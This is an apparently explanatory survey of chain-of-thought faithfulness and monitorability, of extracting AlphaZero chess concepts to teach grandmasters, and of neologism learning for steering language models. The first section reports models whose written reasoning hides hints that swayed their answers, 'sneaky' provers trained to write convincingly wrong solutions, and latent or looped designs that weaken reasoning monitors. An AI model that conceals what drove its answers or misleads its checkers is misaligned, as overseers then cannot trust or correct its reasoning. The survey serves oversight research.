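On the easier questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the reader needed more of the text. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions at similar accuracy, and up to 30% on the harder ones. Part of the gap between the probe and the reader may reflect style, since a writer who already has an answer may still give the reasons first. But the forced answers showed a similar pattern, so on easy questions much of the text was unnecessary for reaching the answer.

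Some of this unnecessary text looks like careful checking. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each chain of thought after which the answer no longer changed, then altered random numbers before or after it. The text after that point had little influence, even where the model appeared to challenge its own result.

Training can weaken dependence too. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only correct answers. They cut each chain of thought after every token and compared the probability of the final answer at that point, p_k, with its probability after the full text, p_T:

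dependence = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most 1 in base 2. If the answer's probability is 95% throughout, the dependence is 0. If the probability is 25% at a cut and 95% at the end, that cut contributes about 0.42.

Dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 17 tasks, the text also became less sufficient, meaning that another model given only the reasoning was less likely to reach the same answer it gave when it also had the question. Where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well or better. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. As in the study of DeepSeek-R1, the text mattered most where the model needed it.

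Yu and colleagues raised both scores without losing accuracy by rewarding them directly. However, *CRoS* (2026) warns that cutting the text also removes information, so a fall in accuracy may reflect the missing information rather than the role of the reasoning. In its experiments, models rewarded for this kind of dependence on their reasoning wrote shorter, less informative text that often failed to derive the answer. Rewarding sufficiency at the same time, as Yu and colleagues did, may reduce this problem.

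### Planting hints

To test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used this method to show that a suggested answer could sway a model without any mention of the suggestion in its explanation.

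In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small models, two Llama and one Gemma, on questions with added hints. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. For every combination of model, hint and data set, when the models switched their answers after being given a hint, the reasoning did not disclose the hint in at least 80% of cases.

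Young found much higher disclosure in 12 newer open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as disclosing the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

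| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's key | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods disagree so much because they measure different things. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young says the models' relative rankings stay stable. The hints were more explicit than in earlier work, which may have raised the rates. These figures show that disclosure is often incomplete, but they depend too much on the method to rank the models.

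*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for evidence of incomplete explanations without using hints, by checking for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might, for example, argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when the question is reversed. Models trained to reason at length did better but still gave some unfaithful explanations.

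Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint does not make an explanation unfaithful, because any short account of a large calculation omits something. They replaced chains of thought that did not disclose the hint with three dots, and in many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, so the text had affected those answers. They also generated many explanations per question, and the chance that at least one of 16 from the Gemma model disclosed the professor hint was close to 90%.

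Despite the 90% figure, someone who reads a single explanation could still usually miss the hint. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time. The distinction between false and incomplete explanations is sound, but a reader who wants to know why the model chose C needs to be told about the professor.

### The accuracy lost to readable solutions

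In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, OpenAI researchers Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured what a model loses when people must be able to check its solutions. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging correctness.

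The researchers then trained the model through a game in several rounds:

1. A much smaller model, the *verifier*, learns to score solutions by how likely they are to be correct.
2. The large model, the *prover*, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
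3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

The sneaky role forces the verifier to look for real errors. In one late example, three rooms have a total area of 1,150 square feet and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution looks sensible except that it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it arrives at four gallons instead of three.

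Over the rounds, contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the original model's. The prover was also much better at mathematics than at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put it at 20 percentage points (60% correct instead of 80%).

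The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It failed when the verifier had a tenth of that, or as much as the prover. The contractors only judged whether solutions were right, so the results do not show that they learned to solve such problems themselves.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the loss could be avoided by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2 7B. Their solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and after a "translator" rewrote its solutions, 56.9% were right. A single model trained with a version of the original game reached only 22.3%. That gap is much larger than OpenAI's, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single model may also have done worse because it couldn't reason before writing its solution.

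Separating the two jobs removes nearly all of the loss in accuracy, but it makes the readable text a post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver, so its steps may be quite different from the solver's. Such a translation is fine for checking a mathematical answer, since a valid proof is valid however the model found it, but it is less useful for finding out why the model gave that answer. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

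### Reasoning in hidden states

Other researchers let the model reason without words. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token (*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, 2026). After several such steps, it writes the answer in text. Unlike a token, which commits the model to one continuation, a hidden state could in principle represent several at once. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that latent reasoning can outperform written reasoning on problems that require backtracking.

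The measured gains from reasoning in hidden states instead of text are mixed. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) introduces a method that was faster than written reasoning and about as accurate on questions that combine two facts. On school mathematics, it was 2.66 times as fast as written reasoning and about 8% more accurate than Coconut, an earlier latent method. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that letting Coconut and two similar methods stop early raised their accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points and cut their latent computation by up to 29%. Both accuracy gains are over other latent methods, so they do not show that reasoning in hidden states is more accurate than written reasoning.

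People can sometimes read a model's hidden states. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model like Steerling-8B, refines a block of text over up to 48 steps and passes both tokens and vectors from each step to the next. If nobody can read those vectors, its longest opaque calculation is up to 28.6 times as long as Gemma 4's. But Engels and colleagues found that they could reduce each vector to its eight most likely tokens without hurting performance. The likelier tokens were mostly guesses at the final words nearby, although many of the others were hard to interpret. If people can read these intermediate states, the ratio falls to 1.1. The researchers attribute this readability to the model's particular design and warn that future models may be more opaque.

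*Looped* models reuse the same layers several times before writing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found no sign that looped models generally disclose less than ordinary models of similar size or depth. In adversarial tests, however, more loops reduced disclosure on three of eight tasks. On logic questions, one small model's score fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight.

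### Whether readable reasoning will last

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several competing laboratories, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". In early 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might change. By September, it was reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

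Optimists expect models to keep needing text for difficult problems. However capable a model is, some calculations will be too long for one pass through its layers. DeepSeek-R1's text was most informative on the hardest questions. Developers can also choose designs and rewards that keep the text useful, which OpenAI calls a core goal of its research.

The pessimistic view is that models need text for fewer problems as they improve. Boppana and colleagues could predict larger models' answers earlier in the reasoning than smaller models' answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that some design changes have the same effect. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Competition may also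 push companies toward models that rely less on written reasoning. After reports that Astra has a looped design, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

These views are compatible if they concern different tasks. As models improve, they can solve in a single pass problems that once required written steps, and writing those steps becomes optional. Text would remain informative for problems at the limit of a model's ability, but that limit keeps moving, and latent reasoning could remove the need for text even there. The evidence from 2026 favours the pessimists about any fixed task, such as school mathematics. For the hardest tasks, whether text stays informative depends largely on whether developers keep building models that have to reason in writing.

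## Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, outputs only moves and estimates of who is winning, whereas a language model writes in words that people know. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, published in 2022, reports that simple models could predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero's neural network.

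In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players. The circles H and M come from the 2025 journal version of this preprint.

### From a line of play to a concept vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. The search program uses these probabilities to explore a tree of moves and replies, then selects the line of play it rates highest. The tree also contains lines that the program explored and rejected.

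Schut and colleagues assume that some concept motivates the chosen line. The plan might make White's pieces more active, for example. If a vector stands for that concept, positions along the chosen line should score higher on it than positions along a rejected line. For each concept, they therefore look for the sparsest vector v that meets this condition:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃.

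Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations in one layer of the network after t moves of the chosen line. The list z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the same for a rejected line that departs from the chosen one after j moves. T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, ignoring their signs. Each part of the formula has a purpose:

- **Minimising ‖v‖₁** pushes most entries to zero. This is how the researchers put into practice their idea that a concept contains nothing irrelevant.
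- **The condition for every t** means that the concept must set the chosen line apart all the way along. Winning a piece on the last move is not enough, because that would not distinguish the earlier positions.
- **The condition for every j** adds rejected lines that depart later. These share more moves with the chosen line, so fewer accidental differences can satisfy the inequalities. The last departure comes five moves before the end (T̃ = T − 5), which leaves every rejected line some length.

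Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are (3, 1, 0) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 1) on the rejected line, and after two moves they are (4, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). Subtracting the rejected line from the chosen line gives (2, 0, −1) and (2, −1, 0). The vector (0, −1, −1) scores the chosen line higher by 1 both times, and the absolute values of its entries sum to 2. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives the same margins with a sum of only 0.5, so the method selects it, and the concept depends only on the first activation.

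This example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher. Without a margin, a vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality as printed and be the sparsest solution.

For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. If a concept concerns only the player carrying out the plan, they compare every second position. They also skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

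Very many vectors will satisfy the inequalities, because a line of ten moves yields only a few dozen inequalities, while the layers that supplied the concepts have 16,384 activations each. The sparsest of these vectors may describe a quirk of one position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates were familiar concepts or applied to a single position. The method also looks for one concept per plan, although a plan may well depend on several.

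### Where AlphaZero might know something people do not

To find promising positions, the researchers compared two late versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo rating points, which means that the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves, since the choice of move there probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late.

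The researchers chose which layers to examine by comparing the *rank* of two tables of AlphaZero's activations, one for positions from its own games and the other for positions from grandmasters' games. The rank is the number of independent directions a set of activations covers. For example, the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a rank of 2 because the third is the sum of the other two. The researchers used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

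| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, or about 5% more, so at least 412 of the directions in AlphaZero's sample lie outside those the human sample covers. AlphaZero's positions are not themselves more varied, because the two samples have almost identical ranks at the input. Schut and colleagues took this as evidence that layers 19 and 23 may contain concepts missing from human games, and searched those layers.

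This comparison is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but it is weak evidence about what humans know. A direction need not correspond to a concept, and some of the 412 directions may be noise. The network also learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may simply make finer distinctions among the kinds of position that occur in them. A grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom appears in grandmaster games, perhaps because opponents avoid it. The comparison would also miss human concepts that AlphaZero lacks, since it represents the human games using only AlphaZero's network.

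A different chess network gives some independent reason to look in the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a model with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Those layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to extract.

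### The teachability filter

A concept, by the researchers' definition, has to help someone else with a task. They tested this first on another network, a younger version of AlphaZero:

1. They collected *prototypes* of the concept, meaning new positions in which the same vector also scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one.
2. They picked a student from the versions saved during AlphaZero's training. It was the latest version that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes.
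3. They trained the student on some of the prototypes, adjusting its move probabilities to match the finished program's.
4. They checked how often the student agreed with the finished program on prototypes it had not seen.

Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought students to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

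Students trained on the prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions, so part of the benefit was general. Positions chosen with a concept vector may be better for learning chess, whatever concept they illustrate.

The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the 20% rule for choosing a student. For most candidates, presumably, even the early versions of AlphaZero already agreed with the finished program too often to serve as students. If so, the figure reflects how many candidates AlphaZero had learned early more than how many cannot be taught.

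### The novelty filter

The second filter asks whether a concept vector resembles the activations from AlphaZero's games more than those from human games. For each set of games, the researchers computed a list of basis vectors, u₁, u₂ and so on, which together describe the main directions in its activations. They then built the best possible copy of the concept vector from the first k of them. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

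novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖².

β and γ are the weights that make each copy as close as possible. If the copy made from human games has an error of 0.30 and the copy made from AlphaZero's games has an error of 0.25, the score is 0.05. Using the same number of basis vectors for both copies prevents the one made from AlphaZero's games from having a lower error merely because those games have a higher rank. A concept passed only if its score was above zero for every k the researchers tried.

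This removed a further 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, then, 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

The test is easy to pass, though, because a concept qualifies even if it can be described almost as well using human games as using AlphaZero's. The candidates also came from positions in AlphaZero's games, which may bias the comparison towards calling them novel. "Novel" here means somewhat more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because the alternative was to argue about descriptions, and any concept described in ordinary words sounds like something people already know.

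### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The participants were four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, a group that included current and former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Every puzzle was a prototype, and its solution was the move AlphaZero chose.

1. In the first phase, the grandmasters solved a set of puzzles without help.
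2. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A player with 12 puzzles had about five minutes to study each solution in the second phase. Nobody explained the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

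| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gave only percentages. It listed the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version gives the score as 7 of 15 but still lists the gain as 6 percentage points, which is the figure for 16 puzzles. The discrepancy is unimportant because the total is 46% or 47% either way.

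One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time drew forward a pawn that had been part of the shelter around the opponent's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, the strongest piece, for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice leaves AlphaZero better off because the shelter is damaged, and it would lose if the pawn had not moved.

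In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move. Much later, it offers a pawn directly in front of its king to open the position at a bad time for the opponent. Players normally avoid exposing their king like this, and the grandmaster called the idea "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

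Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear why AlphaZero's vector groups the two positions together. They looked for clues by relating the new vector to vectors for named concepts, and found links to "space", the amount of the board that a player controls, and to recapturing material.

Another concept is even harder to describe. In one position, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king on one side of the board, and most players would continue with a capture. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side. This gives the opponent time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say the concept is roughly about manoeuvres that span the whole board.

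Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The other five concepts may have been too hard to learn from four examples, or their second set of puzzles may have been harder. There were too few puzzles per concept to tell these explanations apart.

### Other explanations for the higher scores

The researchers randomly divided each concept's puzzles between the two phases, but chance differences in that split probably do not explain the whole improvement. Even if the lessons taught nothing, a player who could solve only two of a concept's eight puzzles would get both in the final phase about 21% of the time, so going from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on one concept is weak evidence of learning. But chance alone would produce a gain this large in the four players' totals only about 2% of the time.

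Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is smaller than their data allow. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the standard error across the concepts must be at least 0.32.

So the players very likely got better at matching AlphaZero, but it's unclear whether they learned the 13 concepts. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might simply expect strange moves in this test and consider queen retreats and sacrifices more carefully. The journal version acknowledges this possibility, which it calls priming, and replies that players at this level search for surprising ideas anyway. That may be true of their own games, but they found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves in the first phase, which left plenty of room for priming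 to improve their scores.

A control group would have helped to settle this. Other grandmasters could have spent the hour studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, a comparison the researchers did run with the student networks. Without recruiting anyone else, they could have given each of the four players some final puzzles from concepts that player had not studied. If scores on those puzzles rose just as much, the players had learned something general rather than the specific concepts. World champions are hard to recruit, but *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), another study of learning from machines, included a comparison group made up entirely of people.

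Using AlphaZero's move as the right answer also has drawbacks. A grandmaster gets credit for learning to imitate AlphaZero's choices but not for finding a different move of equal strength. According to the preprint, players also got no credit for choosing the right move for the wrong reasons. This excludes lucky guesses, but someone has to judge the reasons, and a judge who knew which phase an answer came from could favour the final phase. Grading the moves with an independent chess engine would at least show whether the players' moves were better after the lesson, not just more like AlphaZero's.

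The study did not test the players again later, so we don't know whether they retained what they learned. The results also provide little evidence about weaker players. Schut and colleagues chose champions because only people at the limit of human knowledge seemed likely to grasp concepts just beyond it, and they suspect that others would need to be taught differently.

It is also unclear whether the concepts were new to people. The fourth grandmaster solved 6 of 16 puzzles before seeing any solutions, though perhaps by calculation, without using the concept. The best evidence of novelty still comes from the grandmasters rather than the novelty filter. Four of the world's strongest players, with about ten minutes per puzzle, missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves and found some of its ideas surprising when they saw them.

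The journal version is more careful than the preprint. It gives the number of puzzles as well as percentages, warns that four participants are too few for firm conclusions, and calls the study a proof of concept.

### Chess research since the study

Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster experiment by late 2026. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still finds few attempts to teach people concepts from superhuman game programs. One obstacle to repeating the experiment is that AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. The puzzles are public, however, so other researchers could repeat the teaching half with more players and a control group. They could also extract new concepts from Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero.

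In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) have begun to break down the calculation in Leela Chess Zero's network. They trained sparse replacements for its layers, which split the calculation into features that are easier to recognise. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Features from the replacements for the neuron layers averaged 4.15, those from the replacements for the attention layers 3.73, and ordinary neurons 2.05.

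In their main example, White can deliver checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen. Without search, the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced this error to features that exaggerated the importance of a defensive pawn. A vector extracted from a strong chess network could therefore represent a blind spot instead of an insight. Schut and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from lines that AlphaZero chose after searching, since search would find a checkmate in one.

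*Prism* (2026) matched the concepts of different Go programs on a 7×7 board so that one program could use another's strategy without further training. In two such transfers, the program using the other's strategy won 69.5% and 76.4% of its games against a standard engine. Success depended on how well the source program played, not on how closely the two sets of concepts matched. The paper leaves explaining the concepts to people for future work.

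In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) look for chess ideas without using the network's activations. A language model proposes ideas as short Python functions that return true or false for any position. Their program, BinProp, keeps the ideas that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones and that don't overlap too much with those it already has. To explain a move, it picks the ideas that best distinguish the positions that follow the move from those that follow a weaker alternative.

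To test an explanation, they apply it to three kinds of new positions: those reached by playing the good move and keeping its advantage, those reached by playing the weaker move, and those reached by playing the good move but losing the advantage through a later mistake. The explanation's score is its lowest accuracy across the three kinds. The third kind exposes accidental differences, as Schut and colleagues' late-departing lines do. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two kinds perfectly but still be true after the later mistake. When asked directly for explanations, the language model Claude Fable 5 scored only 3.1%, mostly because it offered such details. With BinProp it scored 29.6%.

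These ideas are far easier to read than a vector with 16,384 entries, but many are familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops, as expected when a language model writes them. They describe which positions are good, not how the engine chooses a move, and the scores leave most of the difference between good and bad moves unexplained.

Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to choose between explanations from BinProp and explanations from the same language model alone. The players preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. The players did not solve puzzles before and after reading the explanations, so the study does not show whether a readable rule teaches a player more than an hour of studying AlphaZero's moves.

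## New words and teaching dialogues for machine concepts

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles were not given names for the concepts and could not ask the program questions. A language model can hold a conversation, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed two ways to use this ability. One is to give a machine concept a new word that both people and the model can use. The other is to have the model teach people in a dialogue that adapts to what they already know.

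### Why existing words may be too coarse

Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words, or *neologisms*, on the grounds that useful words are neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of every chair around one table, and "thing" is so general that it conveys almost nothing. Words that catch on, such as "doomscrolling", fall somewhere in between. Descriptions of AI models tend to miss this middle level. A complete record of a network's calculation is too detailed to reuse, while saying that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is too broad to help anyone control it.

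A familiar word can also have the wrong meaning even when its level of detail is right. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Readers may assume from this label that the activation responds to whatever a person would call sentiment. To avoid this, Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M for "machine".

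Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may be able to convey any concept without new words, but they argue that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine, whereas "house" readily gives "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that people need them to understand a concept the first time. Hewitt and colleagues themselves point out that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, so somebody still has to explain what the new word means.

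### Adding one word to a frozen model

*Neologism learning* adds a word to a finished language model without changing the rest of it:

1. Researchers freeze all the model's weights.
2. They add a new word with its own embedding, which starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding.
3. They collect questions and add a request to each, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. Each question comes with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that does not.
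4. They adjust only the new embedding, so that the chosen answers become more likely.
5. Users put the word in their prompts like any other. Without the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

Let *a* be the increase in the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability since training began, and *b* the same for the rejected answer. In the form given by Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, the loss for one example amounts to

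−log σ(β(a − b)) − log σ(βa),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a constant, 0.2 in their experiments. At the start, *a* and *b* are both 0 and the loss is about 1.39. If *a* rises to 10 and *b* falls to −5, the loss drops to about 0.18. The first term alone would be just as low with *a* at −10 and *b* at −25, although both answers have then become less likely. The second term prevents this by raising the loss to about 2.18.

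### How well the new words control a model

Hewitt and colleagues' first experiments were small. When they asked a Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it answered 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have had a 69% chance. A new word trained to mean "different from the previous answer" made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

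A larger study followed at the ICLR conference in 2026. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught seven concepts to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using 2,100 examples for each. They measured what share of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each word closed:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score).

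Without the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. The last two columns of the table give the results when the researchers replaced the word with Gemma's own description of its meaning.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
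| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

New words can also be used together. The researchers trained three at once, for answers that are short, contain numbers, or have a higher probability under Gemini, a stronger model. A prompt containing five examples was better than the new word at producing short answers (92% against 74%), but the new word was much better at producing answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability (67% against 28%). This last concept is the most interesting of the three, because no ordinary word describes what makes an answer probable under Gemini.

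For concepts that already have names, plain English may work as well as a new word. Park and colleagues trained one new word for answers under 50 words and another for answers that suit young children, using the model Mistral 7B. An ordinary instruction closed 95% of the gap for short answers, about the same as the new word. For child-friendly answers, the instruction closed 86% and the new word 69%. Using both new words together closed only 23% of the gap for child-friendliness. Hewitt and colleagues had better results with combinations, especially after training each word in several kinds of prompt.

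### Asking a model what its new word means

The model receives the new word only as a list of numbers, so it can't infer the meaning from the spelling, and the training examples never define the word. Hewitt and colleagues still asked Gemma for synonyms and asked it twelve open questions about each word. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers call this kind of description *self-verbalization*.

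A model could make up such a description, so the researchers put the description in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. For the longer descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first condensed Gemma's replies into a single instruction. On average, these instructions worked nearly as well as the new words, while single synonyms were much weaker.

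The result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because Gemini could infer a concept from Gemma's behaviour even if Gemma had described nothing. For example, a word that makes Gemma flatter people may also make it flatter the person asking the questions. The researchers suspect something similar happened with "like", which Gemini may have inferred from how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies.

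A description can also have the right effect without being accurate. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, but it is an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters or misspellings. Such replies are wrong, but they may not resemble the examples Gemma learned from.

The synonyms may reflect the existing word whose embedding the researchers copied to initialize each new word. The new word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The new word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma generated the synonyms "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

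### The case of "lack"

Hewitt and colleagues got the idea for plug-in evaluation from a list of synonyms that looked like a mistake. They had trained a new word on single-sentence answers, and when they asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its list included "absence", "no" and "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe became little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

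The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that has the same effect on the model as the learned word but that people wouldn't see as related to it. According to Columbia University's account of the work, "lack" even describes the learned word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone.

Strangeness alone does not explain the effect, because another of Gemma's synonyms, "record", did not shorten the answers. But "lack" may be less alien than the researchers suggest. A person might guess that a "lack answer" has something missing, though the experiments did not test this. Gemma and Gemini are also both Google models, so similar training may explain why they share the association.

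A machine-only synonym such as "lack" is an unfamiliar name for a familiar idea, in this case terseness. Someone who learns it can get shorter answers from Gemma but has not gained a new concept.

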